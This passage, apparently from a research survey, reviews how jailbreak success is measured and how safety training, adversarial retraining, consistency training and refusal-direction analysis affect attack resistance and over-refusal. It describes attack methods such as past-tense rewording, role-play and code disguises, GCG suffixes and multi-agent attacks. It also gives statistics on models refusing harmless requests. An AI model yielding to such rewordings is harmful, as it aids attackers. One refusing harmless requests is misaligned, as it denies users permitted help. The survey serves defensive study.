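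A judge that made the same errors on every kind of answer would still give a fair comparison between original and reworded requests. But rewording can change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, so $\alpha = 0$. It refuses every direct request, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the refusals. It answers reworded requests with vague generalities, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of those. Rewording the requests therefore raises the measured success rate from 2% to 30%, although $\alpha$ is still 0.

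The o1 models' vague answers may have had this effect. Some attack methods also scored well below their originally reported rates under JailMeter's stricter test. Golchin and Wetter required usable details, so their results are less open to this objection.

Judges also miss harmful answers, especially ones that begin with a refusal. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that putting one refusal sentence in front of answers that language models had marked as harmful changed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. Real models produce answers like this. In a sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what was requested.

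Using several judges helps, but the result still depends on how many must agree. Opus 4.8's combined rate would have been 10.39% if one of Franco's five judges had been enough, and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when three or more judges had to agree, but slightly better when one or two were enough.

### Rewordings that change the request

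A drop in refusals after rewording shows that a model relied on wording, but only if both versions ask for the same thing. Jordan deliberately changed what the requests asked for, from something usable to an explanation. Requests selected because a model refused them will include some that it refuses only occasionally, so Jordan estimated how many of the 265 rewrites would have been answered every time by luck. The estimate was about 29, and the actual number was 263. The rewriting therefore explains nearly all of the change, and the models were right to treat the two kinds of request differently.

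The change of tense is harder to classify. Asking how people used to do something can be a request for history or for instructions. A general description of the past answers the question safely, since a good historical answer needn't include quantities or steps. If a model supplies a complete method instead, it could detect the problem from its own answer even if it misclassified the question.

Golchin and Wetter's rewrites preserved the original purpose, but a model can't use a purpose that only the tester knows. If a rewrite removes every sign of bad intent, the model can't distinguish the attacker from an innocent person who sends the same words, so it can't refuse one without refusing the other. It can still consider what its answer would allow someone to do. In the bookshop example, the customer with the party costume may not want to learn the ending, but a truthful answer still gives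 it away. The success of the rewrites is therefore better evidence that the models overlooked the consequences of their answers than that they ignored the user's intent.

Some of the original requests aren't harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities used in the comparison of 17 attacks. Only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers a harmless request, reworded or not, hasn't failed.

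### Outside filters

A reworded request may also get past a filter that stopped the original. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. GPT-4 judged the success rates for direct requests to be 2% and 3%, which would be about one in ten of those that reached the models. Changing the tense therefore helped requests get past both the filters and the models' own refusals, and the filters were partly responsible for the low success rate of direct requests.

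Filters may also affect Franco's comparison. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the persuasion and search attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. Among the searches that returned text, the success rates were much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted adaptive search better than Opus 4.8 mainly because it declined to reply more often. Among the persuasion attempts that returned text, the large differences remained, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

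The empty replies are hard to interpret. A written refusal would contain text, so an empty reply may have come from a classifier outside the model. Fable 5 may also have returned nothing to the most dangerous requests, in which case its remaining replies can't be fairly compared with another model's. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, measures both whether refusals hold under common attacks and whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't score well just by answering fewer requests.

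Other independent tests have examined whole products, including their filters. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. Staff at the US Government Accountability Office also covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), all four chatbots first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. These four tests show that such failures happen, but are too few to show how often.

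Fable 5's good result with FAR.AI fits Franco's figures. In cybersecurity, persuasion and search succeeded on only 0.28% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8. But biology and cybersecurity are the areas where Anthropic puts extra classifiers around its Fable models. Fable 5 may have learned to recognise a dangerous request in any wording, or the classifiers may have caught requests that the model would have answered. To find out which, a tester would have to repeat the attacks with the classifiers switched off.

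## Does training on discovered failures fix more than those failures?

A model that resists an attack after retraining may have learned only to refuse that attack. A better test uses prompts left out of the training, which can be new in topic, wording or method of attack.

Suppose the bookshop retrains its assistant to refuse the customer who wants to dress as the guilty character. A red-teamer can then test a new topic by asking the same costume question about a different novel, a new wording by asking which actor in the film version has to play a prison scene, and a new method by drawing out the ending over a long conversation. An assistant that had learned to refuse questions about costumes would pass only the first test, while one that had learned to protect endings should pass all three.

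### Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on the past tense

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to train away the weakness they had found with past-tense questions. They randomly chose 50 of their 100 harmful requests, made 394 past-tense rewordings, and paired each with the refusal "Sorry, I can't help with that". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. Every version used the same 394 refusals, so versions with a higher share of refusals had fewer ordinary conversations. The table shows harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, with up to 20 rewordings per request.

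| Share of refusals in training data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Harmful answers, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The fix carried over to requests that weren't in the training data. The test used only 50 requests, though, and a model that still failed on 5% of requests would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. The new requests were also fairly similar to the old ones. All 100 came from the same ten categories, such as fraud and malware, so the model had probably trained on several requests from each. And GPT-3.5 Turbo already gave no harmful answers when asked directly, so it only needed to extend its existing refusals to one more grammatical form, not learn what was harmful.

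Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't report how the retrained models handled the future tense or any other rewording. The experiment therefore shows that the fix generalised to new requests in a familiar wording, but not whether it works on new wordings.

The refusals did spread to harmless requests. The over-refusal test used 100 borderline requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, but none were questions about the past. The model became much more likely to refuse in general. Its answers to these requests shouldn't have changed if it had learned only to treat past-tense questions like direct ones. The identical refusal sentence may be part of the reason, since Kim and Kim found that models refuse more harmless requests after training on a fixed sentence than on varied ones.

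Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the same harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 27% of the past-tense harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on both measures, even when only 2% of its fine-tuning data consisted of refusals.

### Training against one kind of attack

Training a model against one attack method can give it little protection against another. Mazeika and colleagues built the open model R2D2 in 2024, using a form of min-max adversarial training in which the attacker was a program called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to a request. Past-tense questions contain no such string, and they raised R2D2's rate of harmful answers from 23% to 98%, according to GPT-4's scores. Future-tense questions raised it to 94%. These were the highest rates among the eight models in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main comparison.

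With Llama-3 as the judge, past-tense requests succeeded against R2D2 only 56% of the time, a little below the 65% for GPT-4o. The study didn't test Zephyr, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to make R2D2. Training against GCG may therefore have helped slightly with past-tense requests, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

Known attacks do stop working on newer models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG strings that other researchers had found by attacking Vicuna, an open model. With Llama-3 as the judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. It looks as if OpenAI patched GPT-4o against one method but left it open to a simpler one. However, Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so the strings may have worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo because Vicuna resembles that model more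 than it resembles GPT-4o.

### More varied attacks

A developer who can't predict the next attack can at least train on a wider range of existing ones. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write harmful requests from the viewpoint of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists. Another model predicted how many of six small models would give a harmful answer to each request. The researchers put requests with a prediction of five in a Medium set and those with a prediction of six in a Hard set. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 Medium requests, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o, and 7,000 general instructions.

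On the Hard set, which has the same style as the training data, the attack success rate fell from 70.37% (577 requests) to 0.37% (3 requests). Results were weaker for other attack methods. The rate for ReNeLLM, which embeds a harmful request in a task such as completing a table, fell from 44.55% to 19.35%. The rate for CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming problems, rose from 2.56% to 3.66%, although it had little room to fall.

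The reduction for ReNeLLM suggests that the model learned something beyond the style of its training data. But Diao and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on 2,000 less varied requests, so the variety of the requests may not have caused the reduction. They reported a small drop in the retrained model's general ability score, from 7.2 to 7.0, but no over-refusal rate. Over-refusal is a particular concern because many of the requests read like ordinary professional questions. Llama 3 70B recognised only 16% of the requests in the Hard set as harmful. Training a model to refuse such requests could easily make it refuse real pharmacists' questions too.

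Yun and colleagues provide a better test of variety, because they gave every reinforcement learning attacker the same search budget and fine-tuned a model on 1,024 prompts from each. Active Attacks periodically retrains the model it attacks, while the best earlier method attacked an unchanged model. A model trained on the earlier method's prompts gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while one trained on Active Attacks prompts gave harmful answers to 0.07% of the earlier method's prompts.

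The final training uses the prompts from all rounds, so repeated rounds contributed to this gain only indirectly, by making those prompts more varied. The variety levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra retraining added only about 6% to the training time.

Training on the prompts also helped models that were not used in the search. Yun and colleagues collected the prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to retrain nine other models with up to 70 billion. The retrained models resisted 97% to 99% of attacks, compared with 56% to nearly 100% after training on the earlier method's prompts.

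However, the attackers in these tests all used the same small language model, and the same classifier judged the answers. The test prompts were new, but they differed less from the training data than a long conversation would. Some were also barely harmful, such as "Is it wrong to dislike someone from a different race?" A model ought to answer that question, but one that refuses gets credit for resisting an attack. Scores on six general ability tests hardly changed, but those tests wouldn't reveal new refusals of sensitive questions.

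Training on varied attacks might help even against new methods if most of those methods recombine old techniques. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* proposes that they do, and reports strong generalisation to unseen attacks after training on varied combinations of common techniques. If the hypothesis is right, a model could resist an unseen attack by recognising its techniques, without reasoning about the harm.

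Training on a wider range of attacks made almost no difference in another experiment. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The defence rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.58% when human-written attacks and GCG strings were added to the training. Either way, it refused about 10% of harmless requests in the over-refusal test. The restricted kind of change to the model seems to explain the high rejection rates better than the range of training attacks does, though only a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same plain requests could confirm this.

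### Repeated rounds and unfamiliar methods

Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI, their automated loop of attacks and retraining, on methods that differ more from the training attacks. They held out H-CoT, which interferes with a model's written reasoning, and X-Teaming, in which several cooperating agents adapt an attack over a conversation. The table shows rates before and after ReSI. The WildJailbreak figures come from a part of the collection not used in training.

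| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

These are large improvements against an unfamiliar method. All four models ended up more resistant to X-Teaming than GPT-5.6 Luna, against which it succeeded 56.69% of the time, the lowest rate among four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested. H-CoT's success rates also fell, from 72–100% to 0–18%. But models that had become almost perfect on WildJailbreak still failed against X-Teaming in 17% to 43% of cases, so a developer who tested only on WildJailbreak would have greatly overestimated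 their safety.

It is hard to say how much the repeated rounds contributed. Safin-1 went through only one successful round, and X-Teaming's success rate against it still fell by 21 points. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI's result against X-Teaming on Qwen, but on DeepSeek it left X-Teaming's success rate at 97.48%. ReSI also tailors its training recipe to each model, so its advantage could come from that as much as from repetition.

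### Training for consistency

Consistency training changes what the model learns to do with a disguised request. Instead of supplying a new refusal, the developer trains the model to respond as it would if the same request came without the disguise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. Let $x$ be a plain request and $\tilde{x}$ a disguised version. The model first answers $x$, and training then makes that answer more probable in response to $\tilde{x}$:

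$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x})\big], \qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model's weights before this training. The formula is the ordinary supervised loss, with the model's own answer as the target. Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The disguises included role-play, added text and long lists of harmless requests that hid a harmful one.

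They also tried a version that trains the model so that its activations on the disguised request resemble its activations on the plain one. The table compares both versions with DPO and with ordinary training on answers from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column covers harmless requests written in the style of an attack.

| Further training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, attack style |
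|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on an older model's answers to disguised requests removed most of the failures, so most of the gain didn't require the model's own answers. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than it did after consistency training. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the rate of harmful answers was 3.9% after training on an older model's answers and 33.7% after consistency training. The tests mixed familiar disguises with new ones, so there is no separate result for the new disguises.

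The last column shows that Gemini answered 25 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack after training on consistent answers. A model that ignored disguises would have kept answering them. Gemini may instead have learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse, which would also reduce the loss because every disguised request in the training data was paired with a refusal. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out the harmless examples that developers normally add, and expect that including them would reduce the problem.

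A model can also give the same answer to two versions of a prompt while processing them differently. A related experiment tested whether Gemma 3 4B gave in to a user's mistaken opinion. Training the model to answer consistently moved its activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the objective while using the same pairs of requests. In their method, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees the plain request and scores each word of the student's answer. The penalty for token $y_t$ is

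$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.1. If both give it 0.6, the penalty is zero. The penalty corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which a fixed set of refusals can't do. But the teacher's probabilities also depend on the student's answer so far. If the teacher's refusals are shallow, the penalty should be large for the first words of a harmful answer and much smaller for the later ones.

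The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests in role-play disguises and tested them on 100 others in the same style. Both the new method and the earlier one, which uses fixed answers, reduced attack success to between 0% and about 4%. The methods differed more clearly when the researchers trained a new attacker against each retrained model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. After the earlier training, the attacker succeeded on 16.9% of requests with Qwen3-4B and 12.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1.2% after the new training. Since the requests and disguises were the same, the changed objective is the most likely reason for the gap, although the length of training also differed.

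The third model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate of 0% with both methods. After training with the earlier method, however, its score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, so it had lost much of its general ability. The new method also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of difficult science questions from 57.1% to 37.9%. The ability tests didn't include borderline harmless requests, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

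Han and colleagues' separate experiment on safety warnings was a stricter test of whether training carries over to new topics, because the training and test facts came from different subject areas. One such fact was that toddlers can choke on whole cherry tomatoes. The new method beat supervised training on two of three models and matched it on the third. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the score on similar harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

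Fine-tuning of any kind may account for part of these gains. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), consistency training on conversations where a user keeps rejecting the model's answers raised refusals of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Ordinary instruction tuning raised them to 65%, about 40% of that gain. Three versions of consistency training that trained the model's internal states lowered refusals to between 34% and 39%. Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well on plain requests, and according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), it doesn't uniformly improve resistance to attacks.

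### Coverage and over-refusal

Retraining on more attacks doesn't have to increase over-refusal. With ReSI, two of the four models answered more of XSTest's harmless requests, and the other two lost only 2.8 points. This may be partly because ReSI can pair the attacks with harmless requests of the same form.

Such pairs aren't enough by themselves. After training with A3, a method built around them, the share of XSTest requests answered fell by 3.6 to 5.6 points on all four models. ReSI's better results may therefore also depend on its limit on over-refusal and its rewards for answering harmless requests in full. XSTest is easy for current models, and ReSI's models might do worse on a harder test. In Irpan and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmless requests answered after consistency training fell by about 12 points on XSTest and 25 points on the attack-style requests.

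How much over-refusal is worth accepting depends on who uses the model. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, raising the share of refusals from 2% to 5% cut successful attacks by 24 points and raised over-refusal by 16. Suppose there are 100 borderline harmless requests for every attacker willing to try 20 rewordings. The change would then cause

$$\frac{100\times 0.16}{0.24}\approx 67$$

extra refusals of harmless requests for each attacker it stopped. That might be acceptable if the attackers wanted help with a poison, but hardly if they wanted to cheat in an exam.

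## What do a model's internal states show about how it refuses?

Two models with the same attack success and over-refusal rates may refuse for different reasons. Researchers look for these differences by examining what each model computes before and while it answers.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that many of these studies use, has 32 layers. After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then look for a direction that separates one kind of request from another.

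The usual method subtracts one average from another:

$$v = \frac{\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\rVert}, \qquad \mu^{\pm} = \frac{1}{|D^{\pm}|}\sum_{x\in D^{\pm}} h(x)$$

$h(x)$ is the vector of activations for request $x$ at a chosen layer and token. $D^{+}$ is a set of requests that have some property, and $D^{-}$ is a set of requests that lack it. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction $v$ of length 1.

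Suppose the bookshop's assistant had only two activations per token. Requests for the ending average $(5, 2)$ and other requests average $(2, -2)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new request with activations $(4, 1)$ scores $0.6\times 4 + 0.8\times 1 = 3.2$. The two averages score 4.6 and −0.4, and 3.2 is closer to 4.6, so the new request looks more like a request for the ending.

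The formula captures every average difference between the two sets, relevant or not, so a direction computed from the bookshop's training data would partly track the word "murderer".

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found a refusal direction in each chat model they studied. Changing the activations along that direction made the model more or less likely to refuse.

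### Registering harm and answering anyway

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of harm. The input to a chat model ends with a few tokens that the software adds after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the message with those at the last added token. They looked especially at cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

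At the earlier token, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, and the difference between those groups gives a harmfulness direction. At the later token, requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so a harmful request that it would answer was grouped with the harmless ones.

Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No" for harmless requests. Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

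The result for the refusal direction is the weaker of the two. "No" resembles a refusal, so a direction that only made negative words more likely would also leave the reply at "No", whether or not the model's judgement changed. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a similar worry on the forum LessWrong, one of the authors agreed that the direction might work by "directly eliciting refusal tokens from the model". This worry applies less to the switch to "Certainly", because making refusal words more likely wouldn't produce it.

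If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks lower the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal high. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It peaked around layer 12, and by layer 27 the directions were nearly at right angles.

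At layer 27, three kinds of successful attack affected the harm and refusal signals differently. With a role-play attack, the harm signal was high and the refusal signal was low. With an attack that hides the request in computer code, both were low. With an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, the harm signal was low and the refusal signal was high, yet the model answered. This last result is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines whether the model refuses.

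Chua and colleagues then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. The harm signal was now about as strong for the role-play and rewording attacks as in other harmful answers, and moderate for the code attack. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, as *Any-Depth Alignment* also suggests. But they obtained the answer-stage direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so most harmful text should score highly on it. A model has to represent a burglary to write about one, but it can do that without assessing whether to continue.

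The directions for requests have a similar weakness. Chua and colleagues derived them from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a general chat dataset. Golchin and Wetter showed that AdvBench is full of alarming words, so the harmfulness direction may partly track those words. This could be why rewording a request lowers the signal. Harmless requests that use the same words would make a better comparison set.

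Whether the final answer is safe also depends on the layers after the harm signal appears. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations at layer 16. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranks the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Changing the processing in later layers could still turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, or the reverse.

### What safety training adds

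Most of these studies examine only finished chat models, so they can't show what safety training contributed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 25 versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, publishes versions from different stages of training. The study tracked a small set of directions that separate text with moral content from neutral text. During pretraining, the directions' similarity to their final pretrained form rose from 0.869 to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them there.

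The finished model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. A comparable random direction would reach about half that similarity at most 5% of the time, so the pretrained model had a weak forerunner of refusal. Post-training seems to have built most of the rest, while reorienting a representation of moral content that the pretrained model already had.

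Reblitz-Richardson also tested what OLMo-3's refusals depend on by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of the causal influence on refusals came from outside the moral directions. Refusals in this model therefore depend on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on its other representations of right and wrong.

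The same test gave a different result for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals did depend on broad moral content, and an unclear result for a Qwen model. Reblitz-Richardson's description of what pretraining supplies as "comprehension" may also be too strong. A detector distinguished moral text from neutral text with 100% accuracy in every version, including one from only 1,000 steps into pretraining. A model at that stage has barely learned to write, so the detector may be using little more than vocabulary.

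Evidence from the opposite kind of training supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal had hardly changed. Fine-tuning can apparently reverse how a model responds to harmful requests without much effect on whether it detects that they are harmful.

### Training on the signals themselves

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a training method that Chua and colleagues built on their measurements. Instead of training only on the words of a refusal, it trains the model to activate both directions whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activations at the last token of the request, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the equivalent for refusal at the tokens that follow. The losses for a harmful and a harmless request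 are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The margin $m$ is the level that each signal should reach. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a role-play attack produces a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For a harmless request, any positive signal adds to the loss.

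Similar losses apply to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The objective also includes the ordinary supervised loss on refusals and a penalty that keeps answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. Because training shifts the directions, the program remeasures them every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

The table compares HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same data and with DPO on other data. Average attack success covers four attacks, including the code attack.

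| Model and training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code attack | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
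| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 32.4% | 39.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, and both models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless requests than before. Their average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same. DPO protected Llama against attacks better than HARC did, but it made the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

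Most of the remaining failures came from the code attack. On Llama, HARC reduced the average success rate of the other three attacks from 46% to 3%. Requests hidden in code produce almost no harm signal in the original model, and Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen an existing signal. HARC therefore seems to make the model refuse more of the requests it already recognises as harmful, without teaching it to recognise many more.

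It is less certain whether HARC makes the model refuse *because* it registers harm. The loss adds two separate terms, and a model could satisfy each one by using different features of the request, so the refusal signal need not depend on the harm signal. The two directions did, however, become more alike in the layers that HARC trained. HARC also penalized drift from the original model on harmless requests, while the supervised training did not, and this penalty may account for some of HARC's advantage on XSTest. The link between harm and refusal is also easy to break, since further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

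### The same base models trained three ways

If the internal mechanism matters, developers will want to know which kind of training produces a good one. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models in three ways. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning to the training answers, justifying each safety decision. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen reference model.

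The models were tested on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 from StrongREJECT (in seven forms, including direct requests, role play and simple encodings) and the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
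| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
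| Qwen3-8B, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In all three models, the refusal directions after plain and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning training. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal signal peaked in the middle-to-late layers after plain or preference training but rose gradually through the network after reasoning training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suggest that reasoning training creates a different pathway to refusal.

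Preference training, which used no written reasoning, had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, though its lead over reasoning training on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. On WildJailbreak, reasoning training improved on plain fine-tuning by only 2.5 points for Llama and 5.6 for Gemma, and not at all for Qwen. These results don't support the idea that training on reasons gives a model a deeper and therefore sturdier basis for refusing.

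Gemma refused far fewer harmless requests after reasoning training (0.8%) than after plain fine-tuning (36.0%). These figures come from a search for common refusal phrases, which may have missed some refusals, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

Preference training used different data from plain and reasoning training, so its results are harder to compare with theirs. Plain and reasoning training used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference training needs pairs of answers, so the researchers assembled a separate set of 11,179 prompts by matching the 4,000 safety prompts to the larger collection they came from. If that set contained none of the harmless instructions, as the description suggests, safety examples made up a much larger share of the training data, which alone could make a model resist more attacks.

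The distinctive geometry may also have a mundane explanation. After reasoning training, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering both harmful and harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, these models are about to start writing their reasoning, while the others are about to start a refusal or an answer. This should make their activations differ at that point, even if all the models refuse on the same grounds.

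### Stock wording and the decision to decline

Kim and Kim's experiments with training data separated the stock refusal sentence from the explanation after it. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for a similar separation inside a finished model, Qwen3-4B. They identified 50 of its 350,208 neurons (individual units within its layers) that strongly affected whether its response started with a refusal word. Setting these neurons to the values they had on harmful prompts made the model refuse all six harmless prompts in one test.

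Liu and colleagues then turned off the 50 neurons and gave the model 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases. In 57%, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, often discussing the legal consequences. Only three responses gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it declines.

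Another of their tests doesn't fit this conclusion well. They report that turning off the same neurons made the model comply with 12 of 14 prompts it had refused. This test used only the first 60 tokens of each response and may have counted any response without a stock refusal as compliance, in which case many of the 12 could be warnings. If the model really did comply, the neurons affect more than wording. The AdvBench result is much larger, but the disagreement between the two leaves the paper's main claim less secure than its abstract suggests.

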